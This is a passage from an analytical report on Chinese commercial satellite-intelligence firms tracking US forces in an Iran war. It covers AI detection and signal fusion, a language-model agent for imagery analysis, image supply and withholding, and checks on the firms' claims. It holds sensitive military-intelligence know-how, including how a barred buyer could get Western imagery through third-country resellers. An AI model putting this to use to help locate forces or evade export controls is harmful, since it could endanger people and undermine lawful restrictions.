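A third method is to run an object detector on photographs from both dates and compare the lists. If it finds 12 tankers on Monday and 20 on Thursday, at least eight have arrived. This needs much less data and tolerates small errors in alignment. Castro Traba and colleagues used it for ships. Their software first drops any ship outside the area both photographs cover. It then pairs the ships from the two dates so that the total difference in position and size is as small as possible, and it rejects pairs that don't fit the general pattern or whose sizes differ too much. Ships it cannot pair have probably arrived,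 left or moved, so the satellite reports only those.

The software was better at pairing similar ships across photographs than at finding the same ship again. When the researchers counted pairs of ships with similar sizes and positions as valid, precision and recall were above 0.8 for all but one pair of images. They also checked the ships' identities against their AIS signals. In one case, precision was 0.92 for valid pairs but only 0.42 for pairs that AIS confirmed as the same ship. Similar ships often use the same anchorage, and one can take another's place between photographs. The researchers also couldn't check ships that weren't transmitting. Comparing two lists of ships can show that the number has changed, but it often can't show that a particular ship stayed.

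Published scores for change detection deserve some caution. Tomanič and colleagues tested ten models on ten image collections under identical conditions and found that simple, older designs frequently beat newer ones once they accounted for the computing power each required. They also cite a 2024 audit of earlier research, which found that about 85% of the test images in one popular version of a collection had leaked into the training set, so models were being tested on images they had already trained on. The collections in the new benchmark mostly show buildings, farmland and floods, so even its more reliable scores only roughly indicate how well software can monitor an airbase.

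### Matching images with radio signals

AIS signals can supply the names of ships in a satellite image. Software uses the position, course and speed in each signal to estimate where the ship was when the satellite took the picture, then pairs the signal with a ship in the image. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) describes how this combination, known as data fusion, can confirm the identity of ordinary traffic and pick out "dark" ships, which appear in the image but are not transmitting. A signal may also have no matching ship in the image because a cloud was in the way, the detector missed the ship, or the broadcast position was false.

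Software most easily matches a vessel to the wrong AIS signal when the vessel's own signal is missing. *Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data* (2025) examined 500 images from ordinary cameras showing 581 vessels, of which 139 (24%) had no AIS data. In nine cases, the software gave one of these 139 the identity of another ship. That is a small share, but warships often switch off AIS in wartime, so an analyst looking for them would encounter missing signals much more often than the study did.

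Satellites can detect ships that are not transmitting on AIS. In two satellite pictures of the port of Dakar, Castro Traba and colleagues matched eight of the ten ships that AIS could confirm, and also one that was not transmitting. They could tell only that it was a ship of the same size in the same place. They would have needed a clearer image or another source to learn whose ship it was.

Analysts tend to use ADS-B signals and satellite photographs one after the other to track aircraft, because most aircraft in the photographs are parked and parked aircraft usually don't transmit. An ADS-B track can show that a transport plane flew to a base, and a later photograph can show what is on the tarmac there. MizarVision's post about the P-8A patrol plane and the carrier Abraham Lincoln combined sources in this way.

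### A language model in charge of the tools

Detection, change detection and signal matching are separate programs, and until recently a specialist had to choose and connect them. Researchers are now giving that job to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *RSure-Agent* (2026) lists about ten such projects, including one that turns a user's request into a series of image-analysis steps and another that plans satellites' work.

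The Chinese version that attracted the most attention is the Air Target Agent System, built by Wang Lei and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Aerospace Information Research Institute. They published their study in a journal of the Space Engineering University, which the PLA's Aerospace Force runs. Kong (2026) described the system in the South China Morning Post on 29 May, in *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting*.

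The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026), a reprint of the article, explains the design, which the researchers call an "AI brain plus tool army". If a user asks for an analysis of activity at a port, the language model splits the request into tasks such as detecting ships, classifying them, analysing the docks and predicting traffic. It assigns each task to a suitable program and runs several programs at once. The system can also combine satellite data with information from drones, security cameras or people on the ground.

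In the port test, the researchers cut the time for a complete analysis by 42%, from 342 seconds to 198. The share of tasks that succeeded rose from 70% to 90%. At one point a recognition model failed because the graphics processor was busy with other work, and the system switched to a different model without human help.

A patent application, *Large model-intelligent agent cooperative dynamic extensible remote sensing target interpretation system* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail about what is probably the same system. Its inventors work at the same institute, and one is named Wang Lei. In this design, the language model identifies which tasks depend on the results of others. A planning module schedules those tasks in order and the rest in parallel. It also chooses an algorithm to suit the task and the type of image, such as an ordinary photograph or a radar image. If a task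 fails, the language model analyses the error, and the system tries again with more time, less data or another algorithm.

The word "targeting" in the headlines suggests more than the research supports. In remote sensing, a "target" is any object the software is meant to find, and Qi and colleagues list environmental monitoring, city planning and national defence among the uses of such systems. None of the steps reported from the port test involved choosing something to strike. The figures measure how quickly and reliably the system finished its tasks, one in ten of which failed. They don't show whether it labelled the ships correctly.

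A language model can introduce further errors. *Remote Sensing Image Intelligent Interpretation with the Language-Centered Perspective* (2025) identifies a basic mismatch between the model's plans, which are in ordinary sentences, and the exact code and settings the tools need. A plan that reads well can therefore call the wrong tool or give it the wrong instructions.

No public evidence connects the Air Target Agent System to MizarVision, Jing'an or the war with Iran. The system does fit the Chinese military's established interest in using AI for intelligence. Recorded Future (2025) found patent applications in which the PLA described using generative AI to process satellite imagery and produce open-source intelligence.

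### What AI adds to the images

The main gain is speed. Li and colleagues processed 15.9 images per second on an old graphics card. Each image is 800 by 800 pixels, so at a resolution of 0.3 metres it would cover a square 240 metres wide. At that rate, one card could scan about 3,300 square kilometres in an hour, not counting the time to load and prepare the files. A base of 20 square kilometres would take around 22 seconds. A small company can therefore check dozens of bases whenever new pictures arrive. The pictures are likely to cost it far more than the computing.

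Labels also let someone with no training learn that the aircraft with a disc on its back is an E-3. A military with experienced analysts needs the labels less, because they would recognise the aircraft anyway, though even they may have more pictures than they can study. How much the labels would help Iran depends on how many analysts it has and which images it can get without the Chinese companies.

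AI can label a photograph in a second, but if the photograph is three days old, the positions it shows are too. That delay hardly matters for a runway or a fuel depot, but it may make the picture worthless for locating a fighter jet that can leave within minutes.

A detector also can't find what a cloud has covered. In one pair of cloudy images of Port Said, Egypt, Castro Traba and colleagues matched only nine of the 30 ships that AIS showed were present in both. In another pair, from Piraeus, Greece, they matched one of three. Radar satellites can take pictures through cloud and in the dark, but their images are grainier, and anyone who wants them has to own such a satellite or buy its data.

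Intent is the hardest thing to get from a picture. Before the war, labelled photographs could show that F-22s had arrived in Israel, but not whether or when they would attack. An opponent who knows that others are watching can also mislead them. When the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, it sent a group of B-2 bombers west over the Pacific for flight trackers to follow, according to FlightGlobal. The bombers that carried out the attack flew east over the Atlantic. Software could have identified and followed the first group correctly, and its users would still have been wrong about the attack's route.

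## Where did the images come from, and could the supply be cut off?

MizarVision has no satellites of its own and does not disclose who supplies its images. The evidence suggests it uses both Chinese and Western images, with China's Jilin-1 satellites a likely major source. American companies have restricted their images of the war zone since March 2026, which has considerably hampered journalists, but Washington has no comparable control over Chinese satellites.

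### Whose satellites took the pictures

Cadell and Li wrote in the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished that some of MizarVision's pictures appear to come from Vantor and Airbus. They added that Chinese state media had earlier described the firm using images from Planet Labs. To prove a picture's source, someone would have to find the same frame in a supplier's archive, with the same shadows, viewing angle and parked aircraft.

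Planet's denial that the wartime images were its own is stronger evidence than a statement of policy would be, because Planet can compare any picture with its own archive. The denial does not contradict the state media reports, which were about earlier work.

Vantor's narrower denial, that it sells no imagery to Chinese entities, does not address the pictures MizarVision posted. It would still be true if a buyer in another country passed a Vantor photograph to MizarVision in Hangzhou. An Airbus spokesperson later declined to discuss the company's policy on images of the region and told the *Columbia Journalism Review* only that Airbus complies with all applicable sanctions and export controls (*Blind Spots*, 2026). Airbus has therefore neither confirmed nor denied that MizarVision used its pictures.

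Ryan Fedasiuk and John Moolenaar both pointed to Chang Guang, which operates the Jilin satellites, as a supplier, but neither produced a contract or an invoice. The claim is still plausible, because a Chinese company buying from a Chinese satellite operator would not have to get around any country's export rules.

Some early coverage took it as settled that the images came from Chinese satellites. In *China's high quality commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance*, Aris (2026) attributed MizarVision's picture of Prince Sultan Air Base to a Chinese satellite. He wrote that, until the picture appeared, people had assumed only the United States had satellites with a resolution of less than a metre. That assumption was long out of date. Airbus sells images of that quality, and Turkey's Göktürk-1 satellite has a resolution of 0.7 metres, as Kelevitch (2026) notes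 in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*. Neither the picture's sharpness nor its Chinese labels, which show only who labelled it, identify the satellite's owner.

### Chang Guang and Jilin-1

Chang Guang Satellite Technology is based in Changchun, the capital of Jilin, the province its satellites are named after. The provincial government and an optics institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped set it up in 2014, so the likely supplier has much closer ties to the state than MizarVision does. Chang Guang launched its first satellites in October 2015. By mid-2023 it had more than 100 in orbit, and it has launched more since. The sharpest have a resolution of about half a metre.

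At that resolution, an F-22 covers about 38 pixels from nose to tail, and the radar dome of an E-3 covers about 18. That is enough to tell a fighter from a tanker and to pick out a radar plane. Jilin-1 images alone could therefore support many of the labels in MizarVision's posts, though Vantor's best pictures would make the aircraft easier to identify.

Chang Guang published a plan for 138 satellites that, in ideal conditions, could together revisit any place on Earth every ten minutes. Some of the satellites take sharper pictures than others, and a customer has to order an image and wait for the download. Even so, a fleet that came close to the plan would give a buyer several chances a day to photograph an airbase.

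American officials have accused Chang Guang of helping Iran as well, but an ordinary sale of pictures to MizarVision would not show that Chang Guang sent any to Iran.

### How a barred buyer could get Western images

Satellite operators sell some of their images through other companies. Apollo Mapping, an image dealer, advertises itself in its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* as an authorised reseller for both Airbus and Maxar, now called Vantor. CJR names several other websites where researchers bought pictures during the war, including Soar in Australia and Up42 in Berlin. Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single image.

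A barred buyer could find or set up a company in a third country and have it order the picture from a reseller. The satellite operator might know only the reseller, or the name of a customer with no visible connection to China. Once the customer had the file, it could send a copy to anyone. Licence terms may forbid this, and the Post found that most large providers have policies against such uses, but an operator would often learn of a breach only if the picture later appeared in public.

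MizarVision could have obtained images through resellers, but no public evidence shows that it did. No reporter or official has named a reseller that supplied the company, or an intermediary that bought for it. MizarVision could instead have copied the Western pictures in its posts from news organisations, since Vantor released some high-resolution pictures of the region to the media early in the war. It could also have labelled old archive pictures. The source matters because stricter checks on resellers would not stop the company from copying published pictures.

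### How American companies restricted their images

Planet Labs has more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the Earth's land every day, which CJR says no other commercial operator matches. Customers can usually see its high-resolution pictures within a few hours, according to Al-Monitor (2026). On 6 March, a week into the war, Planet imposed a 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing The Economist, reported that pictures of the Iranian coast that a researcher had viewed on 5 March were gone when he looked for them the next day.

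Planet soon lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and to allied bases nearby. On 4 April it replaced the delay with an indefinite hold, backdated to 9 March. It told customers that the US government had asked all providers to withhold images "voluntarily". Planet would still release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Reuters reported that the company expected the policy to last until the conflict ended.

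Vantor gave a different account. It told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, and that for years it had reserved the right to tighten access during conflicts. It was limiting who could order new pictures, or buy existing ones, of areas where American and allied forces were operating or that were under attack. The two accounts are hard to reconcile if the request went to every provider. But Vantor's rules already imposed much of what the government wanted, so the government may not have needed to ask. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, writing in The New York Times in November, pointed out that the US government is these companies' largest customer. That makes even a polite request from it hard to refuse.

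The government could have issued an order instead. American operators need a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and its terms let the government make them withhold images for national security. This power is called shutter control, and CJR reports that Washington has never formally used it. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. Since a 2020 revision of the rules, a formal restriction must apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". An indefinite hold across much of the Middle East would be difficult to defend on those terms, and a voluntary request avoided the need to do so.

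Planet has since lifted part of the hold. On 5 July, the trade outlet SatNews reported in *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) that the company had restored its Middle East images, including the archive from the months of the blackout. American strikes on Iran resumed two days later. In their November article, Ballinger and Toombs described access as only partly restored.

### What a delay protects

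Suppose a satellite photographs a warship that can sail at 30 knots, or 30 nautical miles an hour. If the picture reaches an enemy *t* hours later, the ship can be anywhere within 30 × *t* nautical miles of the place in the photograph. On open water, the area to search is a circle:

area = π × (speed × time)²

After 24 hours, the radius is 720 nautical miles and the area is about 1.6 million square nautical miles. The area grows with the square of the delay, so doubling the delay quadruples the area.

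| Age of the picture | Farthest the ship can have gone | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 nautical miles | about 2,800 square nautical miles |
| 6 hours | 180 nautical miles | about 102,000 square nautical miles |
| 24 hours | 720 nautical miles | about 1.6 million square nautical miles |
| 96 hours | 2,880 nautical miles | about 26 million square nautical miles |

The last figure is larger than the whole Indian Ocean, so a four-day-old picture is almost no help in finding a ship now. These figures are upper limits, because coastlines restrict where ships can go, a carrier launching daily air strikes tends to stay in one area, and an enemy can narrow the search with other clues, as MizarVision did when it followed a patrol aircraft towards the Abraham Lincoln.

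An image that is a day or even a year old still shows where a base's hangars, runways, fuel depots and large fixed radars are. An enemy who already has a good image learns little about the buildings from a new one, except what has been built since or what its own missiles have hit. The best argument for delaying images by more than a day or two is that they show damage. If Iran had to wait two weeks to learn that a missile had missed a radar, the Americans would have two weeks to repair or protect the site before Iran could use that knowledge to aim again. Parked aircraft and mobile air defence batteries fall between ships and buildings, since they can leave within hours but may stay for weeks.

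The European Union adopted a restriction that fits this logic quite closely. Its Earth observation programme, Copernicus, gives away images from the Sentinel-1 radar satellites and the Sentinel-2 optical satellites. Sentinel-2's best resolution is 10 metres, which is too coarse to identify a fighter but good enough to find a carrier. On 26 May the United States asked the EU to delay images of part of the Gulf of Oman, and on 13 July EU governments agreed to hold them for 24 hours, according to the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026). The coordinates in the decision enclose roughly 30,000 square nautical miles of sea, about 260 nautical miles across at the widest. A ship at 30 knots could cross the zone in under nine hours, so any ship in an image could have left before the image was released.

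This delay's legal status is unclear. On 29 July the EU declared the decision's publication null and void in a one-sentence notice, *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), which gives no reason and does not mention whether the delay still applies. In September, Kelevitch still cited the decision as proof that the EU will hold back images when Washington asks.

Planet's indefinite hold is much harder to justify by the movement of ships and aircraft. Under the 14-day rule, customers on 4 April could have had pictures taken up to 21 March. By backdating the hold to 9 March, Planet withdrew pictures that were between two and nearly four weeks old. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies accepts that companies should keep their images from helping an enemy to aim. But he told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" and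 that he was not sure the indefinite hold did. He guessed that the real motive was embarrassment over what the pictures had revealed.

A long series of old pictures can reveal habits, such as where crews usually park tankers or which sites an air defence battery moves between, and an enemy could use those habits to predict where equipment will be. That might justify withholding archive images of American bases, but it would not explain why the restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, which Militarnyi lists among the affected areas.

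### The cost to journalists and researchers

In the first week of the war, reporters used commercial images to establish facts that governments had not disclosed or had disputed. On 2 March CNN published a picture of a smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon gave details of the attack. Several news organisations used images to investigate the missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 175 people, most of them children. They concluded that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk. President Trump denied this, but a US military investigation later reached the same conclusion, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

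If the 14-day delay had been in force on 28 February, reporters would have had to wait until mid-March for Planet's pictures of the school. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people are still arguing over what happened. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, told the journalism site Storybench that a two-week delay mainly makes his team less certain early on. Older pictures still help the team work out where a video was filmed, but they cannot show new damage.

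Delay therefore affects journalists and armies differently. Reporters mostly want to see buildings, craters and graves, which stay where they are, so a picture that arrives two weeks late is still useful evidence, though public attention may have moved on by then. An indefinite hold takes away the evidence too. In *'It probably will start a precedent'* (Gohd, 2026), Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, said the hold seemed likely to affect the American public's understanding of the war more than events on the battlefield.

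Reporters found ways around the hold, with mixed results. Bellingcat mapped damage with Sentinel-1 radar data, and New Lines Magazine bought sharper pictures from Airbus. Iranian media had published satellite pictures of damage at American bases, and The Washington Post checked them against Sentinel-2 images and the most recent Planet pictures it could get. Kelevitch writes that the Post's reporters located 128 of the Iranian pictures and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2. They counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that Iran had damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites, many more than officials had acknowledged. Ten of the structures did not appear in Iran's pictures, and the reporters found them by searching older Planet images.

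The Post's count shows that a determined newsroom could still do serious work, but it had to start from pictures that Iran had selected. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that newer Planet images would have let his team measure the damage more precisely and be fully confident that the Iranian pictures were genuine. Smaller organisations had fewer options. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reports that without high-resolution pictures researchers struggle to tell what kind of building a strike destroyed and what weapon hit it, both of which matter in a war crimes investigation. Aid workers also use such images to assess what displaced people need.

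### Does withholding work while Chinese satellites keep flying?

The American restrictions were meant to keep satellite images from Iran, so their benefit depends on whether Iran needed American ones. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any US satellite company, and the pictures of damaged bases that Iran published showed it had other sources. Militarnyi reported that Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the same places after American companies stopped supplying them. If he is right, the restrictions left many journalists and aid groups without images that an enemy with money could still buy elsewhere.

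Withholding images may still have had some value. Planet's daily coverage is unusually frequent and Vantor's pictures are unusually sharp, so an enemy forced to use other suppliers might get fewer or poorer images and pay more for them. The effect on MizarVision depends on how much it gets from each source, which remains unknown. If most of its pictures come from Jilin-1, the American measures could hardly affect it. If it relied on Vantor for its sharpest images, its posts should have become less detailed as Vantor tightened access. Comparing its pictures from before and after March could test that.

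Washington has some influence over suppliers in friendly countries. The EU granted its request, and Kelevitch points out that even the United Arab Emirates' radar satellites, which the operator calls "sovereign", came from a partnership with a Finnish company subject to EU export rules. But the restrictions also give foreign customers a reason to look elsewhere. Some experts told CJR that the blackout could permanently move business from American companies to their foreign rivals. Those rivals include Chinese operators, and such a shift would leave Washington with less control over the supply of images in the next war.

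On this evidence, delaying images of ships and aircraft by a day or two is easy to defend, because it barely affects researchers and makes the images nearly useless for finding a moving ship. A two-week delay around American bases is defensible too, since it slows an enemy trying to assess its own strikes, though it also slows reporters checking both sides. The indefinite hold added little protection beyond the 14-day delay, and it removed evidence that the public had few other ways to obtain.

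## How much of what the companies claimed was true?

MizarVision's posts about American aircraft, missile defences and carriers just before the war were broadly accurate, although most of its exact counts rest on its own pictures. No public evidence supports its bolder claims about Venezuela and real-time missile tracking. Jing'an almost certainly did not intercept two B-2 bombers as it described, because aviation enthusiasts had posted the same recording a day earlier.

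In the table, "confirmed" means evidence from outside the company supports the claim. "Plausible" means the company could have done it with data that anyone can see or buy, but nobody outside the company has shown that it did. "Unsupported" means that the claim rests only on the company's word, or that other evidence points against it.

| Claim | When made | Outside evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
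| MizarVision: 11 F-22s at Ovda | 26–27 February | Israeli reports that F-22s had arrived in the country | Presence confirmed, count plausible |
| MizarVision: radar planes and tankers at Prince Sultan | Late February | The later loss of an E-3 at the base | E-3s confirmed, counts plausible |
| MizarVision: aircraft and Patriot batteries at al-Udeid | 26–28 February | None for the numbers or positions | Plausible |
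| MizarVision: movements of the Ford and the Lincoln | 26–28 February | Public reports of both ships in the region | General area confirmed, exact positions plausible |
| MizarVision: followed the Venezuela build-up "months in advance" | Undated, on its website | None | Unsupported |
| MizarVision: tracks US missiles in Asia "in real time" | Undated, on its website | Satellites take pictures only at intervals | Unsupported |
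| Jing'an: intercepted B-2 radio calls | 2 March | The same audio, posted by others a day earlier | Unsupported |
| Jing'an: 100 warships and 100,000 movements | Undated, about late January and early February | None | Plausible, but says little about skill |

### Aircraft and missile defences

On 26 February MizarVision posted a picture on Weibo of 11 F-22 fighters at Ovda, according to Kharon. MizarVision gave the same total in a post the next day, which Ynet's *New satellite images show US F-22 jets positioned on runway* repeated. Ynetnews reported as fact that the United States had sent F-22s to Israel, but relied on MizarVision for the name of the base. A caption in NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* gives the number as "approximately 11".

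Counts of the aircraft at Prince Sultan vary. Ynetnews described a MizarVision picture of 22 aircraft there, 16 KC-135 tankers and six E-3 radar planes, while FlightGlobal listed seven E-3s and two E-11 communications aircraft. An E-3 may have landed between two photographs. MizarVision may also have miscounted, although an E-3's radar dome makes it easy to tell from a tanker in a sharp picture. The evidence that E-3s were at the base is stronger, because EurAsian Times reported that the United States later lost one in an attack there.

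Ynetnews described dozens of American aircraft beside a Patriot air defence battery at al-Udeid. NDTV's caption for a picture of the base dated 26 February lists only one KC-135, two C-130 transports and about seven attack helicopters. The pictures may show different parts of the base, or aircraft may have left as war approached. An outsider cannot tell which without the time and full frame of each picture.

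MizarVision's best-supported label may be the one it put on the radar and launchers of a THAAD battery in Jordan, an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles. Iran later destroyed a THAAD radar at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base, and NDTV reported that satellite pictures confirmed the loss. But finding American forces in Jordan didn't take unusual skill. The French newspaper Le Monde had analysed Planet Labs pictures of US fighters there in February, according to Pekingnology.

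### How outsiders can check a photograph

Parked aircraft often stay put long enough for another satellite to photograph them. Geoawesome, a publication about mapping technology, recommends comparing a suspect image with earlier and later ones, and with images from other kinds of sensors and from independent suppliers. Analysts can also check whether the data recorded with the image, such as the time it was taken, are consistent.

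The picture contains clues to which satellite took it. Shadows show where the sun was, and the lean of tall buildings shows the angle of the camera. Many satellites' orbits are public, so an analyst who also knows when the picture was taken can look for a satellite that was in the right place.

Hu Bo, who directs a Chinese research group that monitors American forces around the South China Sea, told Pekingnology he was "100% sure" that MizarVision's pre-war pictures came from American and European satellites, and that this method could confirm it. Pekingnology doesn't list the matches, but Hu's group includes former PLA officers and has no obvious reason to play down a Chinese company's achievements. If he is right, the pictures are genuine, the originals are in Western archives, and Jilin-1 was not the source of these images. A MizarVision representative told the South China Morning Post,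 however, that the company used both Western and Chinese suppliers.

Analysts can test a label by measuring the aircraft. *商用衛星解析度達30公分 空軍基地機密無所遁形* (林, 2026) describes how analysts used a satellite picture from 20 June to estimate the wingspan of America's new B-21 bomber at about 152 feet. Along with the E-3's radar dome, wingspan can help distinguish an E-3 from a KC-135. The E-3's wingspan is about 44.4 metres and the KC-135's is about 39.9 metres, a difference of 15 pixels at a resolution of 0.3 metres.

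Such checks were necessary because convincing fakes were circulating. OECD's *AI-Generated Satellite Images Used for Misinformation in Iran Conflict* (2026) reports that Iranian media spread AI-made pictures of destroyed American bases in Qatar. Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) describes a fake picture of a damaged base that was partly right by accident, since genuine images later showed different damage to the base.

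The American restrictions on satellite images made some of MizarVision's posts harder to check than others. Planet's indefinite hold covered only images taken from 9 March onward, so customers could still compare MizarVision's February posts with Planet's archive. They could not check most of the wartime posts this way until Planet began restoring its images in July.

### The errors that outsiders found

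The clearest fault an outsider has identified is an altered image rather than a wrong label. On 28 February, MizarVision posted a colour image of a ship burning at Iran's Konarak naval base. It closely resembled one that Vantor had released earlier that day from its WorldView-1 satellite, which takes only black-and-white pictures. *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* (Werner, 2026) quotes Stephen Wood, who runs Vantor's news bureau, as saying that MizarVision had "colorized it" with an AI program.

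The ship and the fire were real, but the satellite had not recorded the colours. Software had estimated them, so an analyst could not reliably use them to judge the smoke or the paint. Wood's account also suggests that MizarVision took at least one picture from a press release instead of buying it.

Press coverage of MizarVision includes no case of an outside analyst catching it misidentifying an aircraft. That is mildly encouraging, but nobody seems to have published a systematic check. New Space Economy, a trade blog, reports that one MizarVision release catalogued about 2,500 American military assets across the Middle East. An auditor would have to check each item against the underlying images to find out how many of the labels were right.

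MizarVision also chooses what to publish. It has good reason to post a clear picture of 11 stealth fighters and to leave out any scans in which its software found nothing or misidentified a lorry as a launcher. Bill Greer, co-founder of the non-profit satellite service Common Space, warned in To Vima's article that releasing genuine pictures selectively can give a false or partial impression. Readers therefore can't estimate the software's error rate from the posts.

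After the attack on the E-3 at Prince Sultan, an account on X under MizarVision's name wrote that the aircraft had not been active on the runway. It argued that images from 3 to 25 March showed the plane parked in exactly the same position. The aircraft was correctly labelled as an E-3 and the claim is plausible, but the images don't prove it. Crews park at marked stands, and one E-3 looks much like another from above, so the pictures could show several aircraft using the same stand between patrols. Proving the claim would take a mark or serial number that identified the individual plane.

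### The two carriers

Pictures MizarVision posted on 26 February showed the Gerald R. Ford after it left Souda Bay in Crete, with Super Hornet fighters and E-2D radar planes on deck. Others posted that day showed the Abraham Lincoln apparently meeting a supply ship off Oman.

Neither ship's presence was a secret. Trump had announced on 28 January that a "massive Armada" led by the Lincoln was heading for Iran. *U.S. Armada*, from the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, then explained how to follow the ship with open sources. When MizarVision inferred the Lincoln's position from the flight of a patrol aircraft two days after its pictures, FlightGlobal noted that the carrier was already known to be operating in that area. The inference was sensible, but much easier than finding a carrier without knowing where to look.

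The company's description of its method is less reliable than its pictures. The company wrote that satellites had "continuously tracked" the Ford, but 林 points out that nobody sells uninterrupted satellite surveillance, because commercial satellites observe an area only briefly as they pass overhead. A series of sightings can show a carrier's route, but someone has to estimate where the ship was between them.

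### Venezuela, "months in advance"

MizarVision said it tracked the American escalation before the capture of Nicolás Maduro "months in advance". This could mean that the company watched ships and aircraft gather in the Caribbean over several months, which is plausible because it was already publishing analyses of American carriers in 2025. It could also mean that the company foresaw the operation of January 2026, but there is no public evidence that it did.

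A forecast dated before the event would settle the matter, but Cadell and Li cite only the company's website, which describes the success afterwards. New Space Economy's history of MizarVision's work before 2026 covers the Philippines, Pakistan and Russia, but not Venezuela. It suggests, though, that the company could do competent work at the time. In May 2025 MizarVision published pictures of damage to Pakistani airbases after Indian strikes, and images from the Indian company KAWASPACE and the American company Maxar supported them.

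### Missiles in Asia, "in real time"

MizarVision also says on its website that it can "track the entire transport process" of American medium-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific. The company probably means the US Army's Typhon, a trailer-mounted launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles and SM-6 interceptors.

Some of Typhon's movements are easy to follow because governments and newspapers announce them. The US military showed the launcher to reporters at its Iwakuni air station in Japan in September 2025, as Kelly reported for Reuters. In May 2026, Kyodo News reported that a launcher would go to Kanoya airbase in June, according to The Star's *Why US Typhon deployment in Japan poses a threat to Chinese cities* (2026). Asia Times adds that the system's bulk makes it easier to spot in satellite images. A company that knew the date and the base could order a satellite image of the base and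 label the launcher in it.

Following the launcher on the road is much harder. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, says an enemy would have to look for trailer-sized vehicles on highways, islands and jungle clearings. Chinese state media say the Jilin-1 satellites can revisit any location up to 40 times a day, according to To Vima. That is one pass every 36 minutes on average. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 36 kilometres in that time, and cloud or darkness could make the gap between usable images far longer.

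ADS-B can show a transport plane's position second by second if the crew leaves it on, but it doesn't show what the plane is carrying. MizarVision could plausibly find Typhon launchers at known bases and guess which flights carried them. Its claim to watch the whole journey in real time is unsupported. An industry source told Cadell and Li that the company has no real-time access to American imaging sources, which makes the claim even less likely.

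### The B-2 recording

On 2 March Jing'an wrote that its Jingqi system had picked up radio calls from B-2 bombers returning from Iran and had "fully reconstructed" their route. It called its work a "real-time livestream of war, powered by AI". The EurAsian Times' *China “Intercepts” B-2 Bomber’s Signals on Return from Iran?* (2026) gives the call signs of the four bombers as Petro 41 to Petro 44.

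Kharon found that aviation enthusiasts had posted the same clip on X the day before. B-2 crews talk to air traffic controllers over ordinary, non-secret radio channels when they take off and land. The voices may well have been real, but hearing them doesn't require detecting a stealth aircraft by radar or breaking a code. Experts told Kharon that the interception claim was almost certainly exaggerated.

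Distance also counts against it. Aircraft voice radio travels roughly in a straight line, so the curve of the Earth limits how far away a receiver on the ground can be:

range in kilometres ≈ 4.1 × √(aircraft's height in metres)

A ground receiver can pick up signals from a bomber at 12,000 metres from about 450 kilometres away. Hangzhou is more than 5,000 kilometres from Iran. Jing'an would have needed a receiver near the bombers' route, a suitable satellite or somebody else's recording. The earlier post on X makes somebody else's recording the simplest explanation.

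An outsider can't verify a radio interception the way they can verify a photograph of an airbase. A radio call lasts seconds, and nobody can record it again afterwards. An audio file doesn't show where the receiver was or who owned it, and a copy sounds the same as the original. Jing'an could have supported its claim by releasing the raw radio signal, with its frequency and exact time, and bearings on the aircraft from several receivers, but it released none of this. A second recording can confirm that a call took place, but in this case it undermined Jing'an's claim that it had intercepted the call on its own.

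The reconstructed route has a similar weakness, since a line on a map can look precise even when it is a guess. Joseph Wen of the Taiwan Defense Studies Initiative told Kharon that estimating a B-2's route involves subjective judgement and that Jing'an had probably drawn on earlier missions, such as the American strikes on Iran in 2025.

Jing'an has made similar claims about B-52 bombers. Cadell and Li place these interceptions near Venezuela in October, while The EurAsian Times reports a claim from January about patrols near Taiwan and the South China Sea. These may be separate claims, and neither article offers independent evidence for them. Rick Joe, an analyst of the Chinese military, told The EurAsian Times that the chance of a real B-2 interception was "not zero" but that nothing backed it up.

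MizarVision took a more credible approach to the same problem. In April it published a study that inferred where bombers had been from the movements of American refuelling aircraft, which often do broadcast their positions. Fu Qianshao, a former Chinese air force officer, told the South China Morning Post that this allowed a fair assessment, because tankers circle in zones that planners usually set in advance. Other analysts could use archived flight data to confirm the tankers' tracks, but matching a particular tanker to a particular bomber would still involve guesswork. EurAsian Times could not verify the results.

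### What 100,000 movements amount to

Jing'an's figures of more than 100 warships and over 100,000 movements sound impressive mainly because the company doesn't define a movement. If it counts each position report, a handful of aircraft could produce 100,000 in a day, since an aircraft that broadcasts its position once per second sends that many in about 28 hours of flying. Jing'an said it had followed dozens of aircraft over several days.

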